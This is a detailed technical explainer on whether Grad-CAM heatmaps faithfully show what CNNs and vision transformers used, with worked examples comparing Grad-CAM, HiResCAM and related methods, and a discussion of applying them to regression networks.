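# Grad-CAM for regression and for vision transformers: do its heatmaps show what the network used?

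## Networks, heatmaps and the meaning of faithfulness

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that processes images. It produces a heatmap, an image-sized map that scores each region by its importance to one output of the network. For example, if a network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", a radiologist can lay the heatmap over the X-ray and check whether the high scores fall on the lungs or on lettering in the corner.

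*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method designed for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), mainly those that sort images into classes. Researchers have since applied it to networks that predict a quantity, such as a person's age, and to vision transformers, which process images differently. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on methods of this family and found that researchers still test the heatmaps in many incompatible ways. So a heatmap may not mean the same thing when the method is applied to a new kind of network.

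### Inside a convolutional network

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across them. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine for each channel. At every position, the layer multiplies the 27 numbers under the filter by those weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, where a high number marks a place that matches the filter's pattern. In the first layer of a trained network, the patterns are often just edges and blobs (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

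A layer has many filters, and each produces a feature map. These maps become the input channels of the next layer. Between layers, most CNNs apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After some layers they also apply pooling, which shrinks each map by keeping only the largest number in each small window.

Convolutional layers preserve position, which is the important property for heatmaps. The network applies the same filter at every position, so if the object moves to the right in the image, the high numbers move to the right in the feature map. VGG-16, a widely used CNN, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layers produce feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, or one cell for every square of 16 by 16 pixels. Each cell's value depends on a wider area than its own square, because every layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before. The fully connected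 layers that follow mix all positions together and lose the spatial arrangement. Selvaraju and colleagues give this as their reason for reading the heatmap off the last convolutional layer.

A classifier outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores have no unit, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A regression network instead outputs a quantity, such as an age in years or a volume in millilitres.

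A classification network and a regression network can be identical up to the last layer. Birchfield builds an object detector from an ordinary stack of convolutional layers by giving it four numerical outputs, for the centre, width and height of a box around the object. But the two kinds of output mean different things. A higher "dog" score means more evidence for a dog, whereas a higher predicted age isn't more evidence for anything. A region of a brain scan that lowers the predicted age from 70 to 60 is as much a part of the answer as one that raises it.

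### Inside a vision transformer

Transformers come from language processing, where they handle a sentence as a sequence of word-like pieces. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the design to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, the number of patches is

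$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196.$$

The network flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper, each token has 768 entries. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, because the tokens would otherwise carry no information about where their patches came from. It also puts a class token, written [CLS], at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token doesn't come from a patch, and the classifier uses only the final version of this token to make its prediction.

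The tokens then pass through 12 layers. Writing $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, each layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. An attention head computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the keys of all 197 tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to one. Token *i* then receives the weighted average of all the value vectors. The weights for all tokens form a 197 by 197 matrix called the attention map. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single image yields 144 attention maps. Each weight only sets how much of one token's value vector flows into another token. Whether that raises or lowers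 the final output depends on the rest of the network's computation, so attention maps can't be treated as ready-made heatmaps.

The other parts of the formula also matter for tracing an output back to the image. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each token to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one (and then applies a learned scale and shift), so changing one entry alters all the others. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The terms "$+\,z_{\ell-1}$" and "$+\,z'_\ell$" are residual connections, which add each step's result to the tokens it started from. Information can therefore pass through a layer without going through attention, and an attention map does not show this route.

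The 196 patch tokens form a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as the last feature maps of VGG-16, but the two grids represent the image differently. A CNN has locality built into every layer, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, while attention in a ViT spans the whole image from the first layer on, and the model has to learn the spatial relations between patches from scratch. By the last layer, the token that began as the top-left patch may hold information from anywhere in the image.

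### Sensitivity and contribution

Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure sensitivity. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. But people often want a heatmap to show how much each part of the image contributed to the output, which can differ from sensitivity even in the simplest possible model.

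Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a formula for the capital they produce in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. Suppose somebody put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, ending with \$115,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of \$105,000 from the first investment and \$10,000 from the second (the paper misprints this as \$1,000), which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient shows where the next dollar would earn the most, while gradient times input shows how much of the final capital came from each investment.

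A variable's gradient and its contribution to the output can also have opposite signs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses a two-variable linear forecast with an output of 2 at the input (1, −1). The second variable has a gradient of −1 but contributes +1 to the output, because its value is negative.

The pattern is much the same with a trained network. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from a known formula, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, and trained a network to predict $Y$. For the three variables that enter linearly, the gradient was close to 1 whatever values the variables had, and gradient times input recovered their actual effects.

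But a contribution has to be measured from some baseline, and gradient times input uses zero. $X_2$ averages 2 in these data, so it contributes about 2 on average when measured from zero, but about nothing when measured from its own average. Gradient times input can also differ from the contribution when the function is curved. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, it gives 18, while the output is only 9. Networks have many curves and kinks, so in general the product only approximates the contribution. Grad-CAM combines gradients with feature maps differently, by averaging the gradients over each map and using the averages to weight the maps.

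### Faithful and plausible heatmaps

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. A heatmap for "horse" that highlights the horse is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network used the horse.

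A standard example shows how a plausible heatmap can differ from a faithful one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that were trained on the same photographs and recognised horses accurately. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, and one classifier's heatmap fell mostly on that tag. When the tag was removed, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap was therefore faithful despite looking odd, and a more plausible heatmap highlighting the horse would have been wrong.

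That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a neural network. The heatmaps for the neural network in the comparison highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected the network. But neural networks also take such shortcuts. The same network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding along the image borders, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a version of VGG-16 that uses watermarks in Chinese characters to predict the class "carton".

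Birchfield, in lecture notes written largely by an AI model, plants a shortcut and checks whether Grad-CAM finds it. A small CNN learned to tell cats from automobiles using training images in which every automobile had a white 5 by 5 square in the top-left corner. It scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. On the marked images, the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap always fell inside the square; for a second network, trained without the square, it never did. On unmarked images, the first network's peak still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time. Birchfield takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM can expose a shortcut even when its trigger is absent. But a heatmap is supposed to explain one particular image, and a peak that stays in the corner whether or not the square is present may reflect the network's general behavior more than what is in that image.

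Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people whether a heatmap looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparison with human-provided labels, because labels reflect what the model *should* do. Looks can mislead, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran a plain edge detector over photographs and got pictures strikingly similar to the heatmaps of some published methods, although an edge detector involves no trained network.

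Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers cannot directly observe why a network produced an output, so they use indirect tests to judge whether a heatmap is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such tests for language models rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Four kinds of test are common for image heatmaps.

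- Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of their heatmap score, highest first, and insertion adds them in the same order to a blurred copy. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, count a heatmap as good if the class probability falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion.
- Overlap tests measure localisation, for instance by checking whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. They can penalise a faithful heatmap: if a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, Petsiuk and colleagues observe, a heatmap on the road is correct and still scores as a miss.
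- In tasks with a known signal location, the experimenter constructs the images so that the information needed for the answer sits in a known place. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, uses questions about single objects in artificial scenes and measures how well the heatmap concentrates on the object in question.
- Weight randomisation replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap barely changes, Adebayo and colleagues argue, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

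### Which steps depend on what

The reasons that Selvaraju and colleagues give for Grad-CAM's design suggest which of its steps depend on the network being a CNN and which on its being a classifier. Taking the gradient requires neither, because the output can be any differentiable quantity. Reading the heatmap off a late layer relies on convolutional features keeping their place in the image, which a transformer's tokens are not guaranteed to do. The last step discards every negative value in the map, on the grounds that negative pixels probably belong to other categories, but a network that predicts age has no other categories.

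## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for a CNN classifier

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network, which produces the feature maps and class scores, and a partial backward pass, which produces the gradients. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the chosen layer, $Z$ the number of cells in each map, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before the softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues compute one weight per feature map and then combine the maps:

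$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to feature map $k$, averaged over all positions in the map. The sum adds the weighted maps cell by cell, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The result is a grid the same size as the feature maps. The software enlarges this grid to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

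### What each step assumes

The formula works at any convolutional layer, but the choice of layer matters a lot. Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse at earlier layers. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) saw the same pattern in seven networks, where Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the last convolutional layer. They also point out that a heatmap from that layer explains only the computation after it, which is a much easier task than explaining the whole network.

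Averaging the gradients assumes that a feature counts equally towards the class wherever it appears. If one channel responds to fur, then fur in a corner gets the same weight as fur in the centre. Most later variants keep this assumption. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole family of methods as weighted sums of feature maps, with one weight per channel and different ways of calculating the weights.

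Multiplying each weight by the activation uses zero as the baseline, as gradient times input does. Both methods are only approximations in a nonlinear network. Zero is a natural baseline here because feature maps that have passed through a ReLU are never negative.

The final ReLU is based on the assumption that only evidence *for* the class is of interest. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step on ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and comparing it with the labelled object. Removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. But this test measures localisation and can't settle which formula is right. In the same experiment, replacing every gradient by its absolute value lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though this discards the distinction between evidence for and against the class. The negative evidence can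 also be recovered easily by flipping the sign of the gradients before the ReLU, which gives a second heatmap of the regions that lower the score.

The last step is usually to rescale the heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still does. Rescaling makes heatmaps easy to display but removes the absolute magnitude of their values, so weak evidence for one class can look as vivid as strong evidence for another. Selvaraju and colleagues used a heatmap's peak value to judge whether a predicted class was in the image.

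### Raw scores or probabilities

Grad-CAM normally takes the gradient of the raw class score, before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, even if that amount depends on the image. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used this to move a heatmap without changing the network's probabilities. They modified VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, by adding to every class score ten times the total activation in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. The Grad-CAM heatmap for a soccer ball moved to the top-left corner, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move.

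This network is contrived, but training does not constrain the part that all the scores share, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. A raw-score heatmap may therefore include regions that raise every class's score equally and have no effect on the decision.

The obvious remedy is to take the gradient of the probability instead. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out what this does. If $E_c$ is the raw-score heatmap for class $c$ before the ReLU, and $p_c$ is the probability of that class, then the probability heatmap is

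$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

The probability version subtracts the heatmaps of the competing classes, so anything they share with the target class's heatmap cancels out. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the raw-score heatmap for "tiger cat" also covered the dog, while the probability heatmap did not. But when the network gives one class a probability very close to 1, every other $p_k$ is close to zero and the whole heatmap fades. This happened with a picture of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Lerma and Lucas had reached a similar view in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). They generally favour probabilities, but allow that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores because its gradients can vanish. As a compromise, Cai adds the raw score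 to the logarithm of the probability and takes the gradient of the total.

### Networks that end in global average pooling

Grad-CAM's averaging step comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed for one particular type of network. After the last convolutional layer, such a network replaces each feature map by its average, an operation known as global average pooling. A single linear layer then turns these averages into class scores. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$, the score is

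$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The second form swaps the order of the two sums, which splits the score into one term per cell. Zhou and colleagues use these terms, up to a constant factor, as their heatmap. Before any rescaling, the terms add up exactly to the class score, a property called conservation. This holds because they set the linear layer's bias (its constant term) to zero. With a bias, the terms add up to the score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues note that the same technique can be applied to regression.

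For this type of network the gradient is easy to find. Raising any one cell of feature map $k$ by a small amount raises the map's average by $1/Z$ of that amount, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

at every position. The average of a constant is the same constant, and Grad-CAM's averaging step therefore changes nothing. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a factor of $Z$ that disappears in the rescaling. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, without averaging, also gives the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call this unaveraged version HiResCAM.

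Many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, have this design, so the choice between the three methods makes no difference at their last convolutional layer. The weights themselves make a large difference, however. Cai tested ResNet-18 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using the combined score described above, and measured how much the network's confidence fell when it was given only the parts of each image that the heatmap highlighted. The average drop was 19% with Grad-CAM's weights and 71% with random ones.

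To use CAM on other networks, you have to rebuild them. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers of a VGG network, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained it, which raised its classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM works on the original network because it uses gradients in place of the weights $w_k^c$. But in the original network, the gradient usually varies across a feature map.

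### Where averaging fails

A very small network is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the last convolutional layer has one feature map of 2 by 2 cells, and that a linear layer gives each cell its own weight:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is $3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 2 = 4$. The top-left cell added 6 to the score and the top-right cell subtracted 2.

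In a linear layer the gradient is simply the weight, so Grad-CAM averages the four weights and gets $(3 - 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5$. Multiplying the feature map by 0.5 gives

$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{activation} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM highlights both top cells equally, although one of them lowered the score. The ReLU can't correct this, because the averaging has already removed the minus sign. The Grad-CAM cells also add up to 2 instead of 4, so conservation fails.

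Two small changes to the example produce different errors. If the bottom cells also had an activation of 2, the score would still be 4 because their weights are zero, but Grad-CAM would give all four cells a value of 1, including the two that don't affect the score. If the top-right weight were −5 instead of −1, the average weight would be −0.5. Every active cell would then be negative, and the heatmap would be blank after the ReLU, even though the top-left cell still added 6 to the score.

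With a single channel, Grad-CAM can only reproduce the feature map's pattern or invert it. A real network has hundreds of channels, so the combined heatmap can show more varied patterns, but Grad-CAM still gives each channel one weight for the whole image.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM leaves out the average and multiplies every activation by the gradient at the same position:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

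Draelos and Carin prove that this is exact for a CNN with one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. Such a layer gives each cell of each feature map its own weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so the score is

$$y^c = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b^c.$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so HiResCAM gives cell $(i,j)$ the value $H^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$, which is the term that cell adds to the score. The cell values sum to $y^c - b^c$, and setting all the activations in one cell to zero would lower the score by exactly that cell's value. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's weights with their average, so this proof does not apply to it.

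The guarantee holds only if the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows it. VGG-16 has three, with ReLUs between them, so neither method has a guarantee there. For such cases, Cai offers a weaker justification based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among players. A cell's Shapley value is the change in the score when that cell is added, averaged over every order in which the cells could be added. If a linear approximation replaces the later layers, each cell changes the score by its gradient times its activation, whatever cells are already present. HiResCAM then gives each cell its Shapley value, but only as far as the approximation holds.

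Cai also gives the best argument for averaging, which is that individual gradients can be noisy or vanish, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. Noise is a problem in earlier layers, where Rao and colleagues found that gradient times activation localised poorly. But at the last convolutional layer, gradient times activation localised about as well as Grad-CAM, so averaging has little noise to remove there.

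To measure how much Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. They replaced global average pooling with a fully connected layer because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical heatmaps. They then computed the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the cells. The distance was zero for every class with HiResCAM, as the proof had already guaranteed. Grad-CAM's distance was never zero, and its class averages ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet variant.

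Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin measured the overlap as the area that the heatmap and the object share, divided by the area that they cover together:

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Draelos and Carin also showed 42 online workers pairs of heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class, without revealing which method had produced which. In 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM heatmap as the one focused on the object, although Grad-CAM was the less faithful method. They suggest that averaging spreads the heatmap beyond the cells that the network used, and that the extra area often happens to cover more of the object.

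Grad-CAM can still be useful on networks without a guarantee, because even a rough heatmap can reveal a large shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added more female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

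Their more direct test of faithfulness gave a weaker result. They covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the patches. Guided backpropagation, an older pixel-level method, reached 0.168.

### Regions that the network cannot use

The averaging error is easiest to demonstrate when part of the image cannot affect the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a network from a version of VGG-16. They permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images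 correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this change.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind part. They made one set by combining pieces of real photographs and the other with an image generator. They scored each heatmap by dividing the magnitude of its values in the blind part (the square root of their summed squares) by the magnitude of the whole heatmap. On their scale of 0 to 100, a faithful heatmap would score 0 and a completely uniform one would score 49.

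| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM find the weights without gradients, by running the network again on altered images or feature maps. Their scores are close to Grad-CAM's, which suggests that the error comes from using a single weight per channel. HiResCAM scores zero because a cell with no path to the output has a gradient of zero. This is true in any network, including this one, which has several fully connected layers.

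Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights, in which the lower half of the feature maps is disconnected. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't completely black, even in the disconnected half. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network. Random weights are negative as often as positive, so the expected value before the ReLU is zero, and it becomes positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

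Rao and colleagues got a similar result with a different design. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, with the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and gave each photograph its own classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore couldn't depend on the other three. Grad-CAM still highlighted both photographs of the class, while gradient times activation stayed almost entirely in the top-left corner.

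Both experiments use networks that the researchers deliberately cut, and the test images place a matching object where it will make the heatmap misleading. In an ordinary network with fully connected layers, the weights vary across the image but are rarely zero over a whole region, so these scores don't show how large the error usually is. But they show that a common check can miss the error. Grad-CAM passes the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues because its heatmaps depend on the trained weights, even though they can put those weights in the wrong places.

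### From cells back to pixels

HiResCAM's guarantee covers the cells of the last convolutional layer, but people view the heatmap over the image. The grid is enlarged as if each cell represented the pixels directly beneath it, but each cell depends on a wider area, called its receptive field. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that, in the worst case, the heatmap can completely miss the pixel responsible for the prediction.

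In VGG-16, the filters and pooling steps let a cell in the last convolutional layer depend on a square of 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of the image. The enlarged heatmap assigns that cell's value to an area of only about 16 by 16 pixels.

In the blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the lower nine rows of the HiResCAM heatmap are always zero, so the enlarged heatmap is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. But only the bottom 24% of the image is cut off from the output. The rest of the blank area can influence the output through the receptive fields of cells higher up, yet HiResCAM never highlights it. Grad-CAM, by contrast, marks pixels that the network can't use.

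The full receptive field overstates the problem, because pixels near its edge usually have very little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, and that the pixels with significant influence fill only a fraction of the full field. This helps explain why enlarged heatmaps often highlight the right object.

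*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaces ordinary enlargement of the heatmap by spreading each cell's value over the image as a bell curve whose width matches the effective receptive field. The resulting heatmap more accurately shows which pixels a cell may depend on. But the method uses the same curve for every cell, whereas the pixels that actually influenced a cell depend on the image, because each ReLU passes some signals and blocks others.

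## Grad-CAM when the output is a number

To use Grad-CAM on a regression network, you replace the class score $y^c$ with the predicted quantity $\hat y$ and change nothing else:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Here $M$ is the map before the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues allowed the output to be "any differentiable activation" from the start, and applied the method to the log probability of a whole caption. Regression is simpler in one respect: it has no softmax, so there is no need to choose between raw scores and probabilities. But the last two steps, the ReLU and the rescaling, were designed for class scores, and they discard much more useful information when the output has a sign and a unit.

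### A heatmap in years

Suppose the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer with an output bias $b$:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

As in a classifier of this design, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$. Adding up all the cells of the map gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \hat y - b.$$

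Each cell therefore holds a share of the prediction, in the same unit as the prediction. If the output is an age in years, a cell with a value of 2 added two years. (If the network was trained on standardised ages, the values have to be multiplied by the standard deviation first.)

Wang and Yang (2017) made early use of this property in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Deep Convolutional Networks*. They trained CNNs to grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from 0 to 4, and called the heatmap a regression activation map. Their formula has no bias term, and it omits the factor $1/Z$ because they write the pooling step as a sum. With ordinary average pooling, the cells would add up to $Z$ times the prediction. One of their maps had 56 by 56 cells, so reading its values as grades would then be wrong by a factor of 3,136.

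To get finer heatmaps, Wang and Yang removed layers from one of their networks and fine-tuned two versions, one for 128-pixel images and one for 256-pixel images. They then averaged the two versions' heatmaps, so the result doesn't explain either version's prediction. They judged it by eye, matching bright areas to known signs of the disease, such as narrowed arteries. This makes the heatmaps plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful.

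### What the bias does

The bias is what the network would predict if all its last feature maps were zero. It needn't be the average age in the training data, and there may be no image that produces it. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Respond-CAM*, derive the same kind of equation for classifiers and then drop the bias, because it was negligible next to the class scores in their networks. You can't assume the bias is negligible in regression, where it may be larger than the rest of the prediction.

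The position of zero in the map is also somewhat arbitrary. Two networks can make identical predictions even if one has a bias of 35 years and the other replaces that bias with an extra feature map that equals 1 everywhere and has a weight of 35. The second network's heatmap spreads those 35 years evenly, so with 49 cells, each gains about 0.7 years, which is enough to turn a slightly negative cell positive. A cell's sign is therefore relative to a zero point that happened to result from training, which is one reason to compare a prediction with an explicit reference value instead.

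### Networks with other endings

HiResCAM's guarantee also holds for regression. If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the heatmap's cells add up to $\hat y - b$. Draelos and Carin point out that such a network is an ordinary linear regression on features that the convolutional layers extract, and the heatmap shows the terms of that regression.

The values in a Grad-CAM map don't necessarily add up to the network's output. Zhao and colleagues measured this gap in two classifiers that sorted simulated 3D microscope images of large molecules into 23 classes. In the first classifier, the sum of the map differed from the class score by 15.3 on average, and by 21.1 when the images were noisy. Zhao and colleagues show that the sum is correct if the activations and gradients within each feature map are uncorrelated, meaning that the average of their products equals the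 product of their averages.

Their own method, Respond-CAM, gives more weight to the gradients at positions with high activations:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,\partial \hat y/\partial A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}.$$

This reduced the two errors to 0.6 and 1.0. But the total can be correct even when the values of individual cells are wrong. In the earlier 2 by 2 feature map, the top two cells added 6 and −2 to the output. Respond-CAM computes a weight of $(6-2)/4 = 1$ and gives both cells a value of 2. The total of 4 is right, but the top-right cell appears to have raised the output when it lowered it.

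### What the ReLU and the rescaling remove

Suppose a network predicts age from a brain scan and has an output bias of 35 years. For one person, region A adds 10 years, region B subtracts 15, and the rest of the image contributes nothing, so the prediction is $35 + 10 - 15 = 30$ years.

Region B mattered most, but the ReLU sets its value to zero. The heatmap then shows only the region that raised the predicted age, even though the prediction ended up below the bias. The original reason for the ReLU was that negative values probably belong to other classes, which doesn't apply when the output is an age.

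Rescaling then divides the map by its highest value, so the 10 years in region A become 1. Suppose that for a second person, region A adds only 1 year and region B subtracts 6. The prediction is again 30 and the heatmap is identical, although region A contributed ten times as much for the first person.

Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025) use both steps in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*. They trained a 3D CNN to predict age from maps of how closely activity across the brain follows activity in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. In 708 adults aged 36 to 90, the average error was 7.3 years. For the heatmaps they used LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell by its own gradient, ignores cells whose gradient is negative, and combines maps from several layers.

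They justify using it on a regression network only briefly. They leave out the step that turns a score into a class label, and conclude that the heatmap shows the regions that contributed most to the predicted age. But LayerCAM discards negative gradients before it adds the channels together. If one channel in a cell adds 3 years and another subtracts 10, the cell gets a value of 3, even though the cell lowered the prediction by 7 years. This could matter a lot in their data, because connectivity in the highlighted regions falls with age, so strong connectivity there may well lower the predicted age.

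They could have avoided the problem by multiplying gradients by activations at the last pooling step. Their network ends in a single linear layer on the flattened feature maps, so these products would have divided the prediction exactly among image regions, though on a coarse grid.

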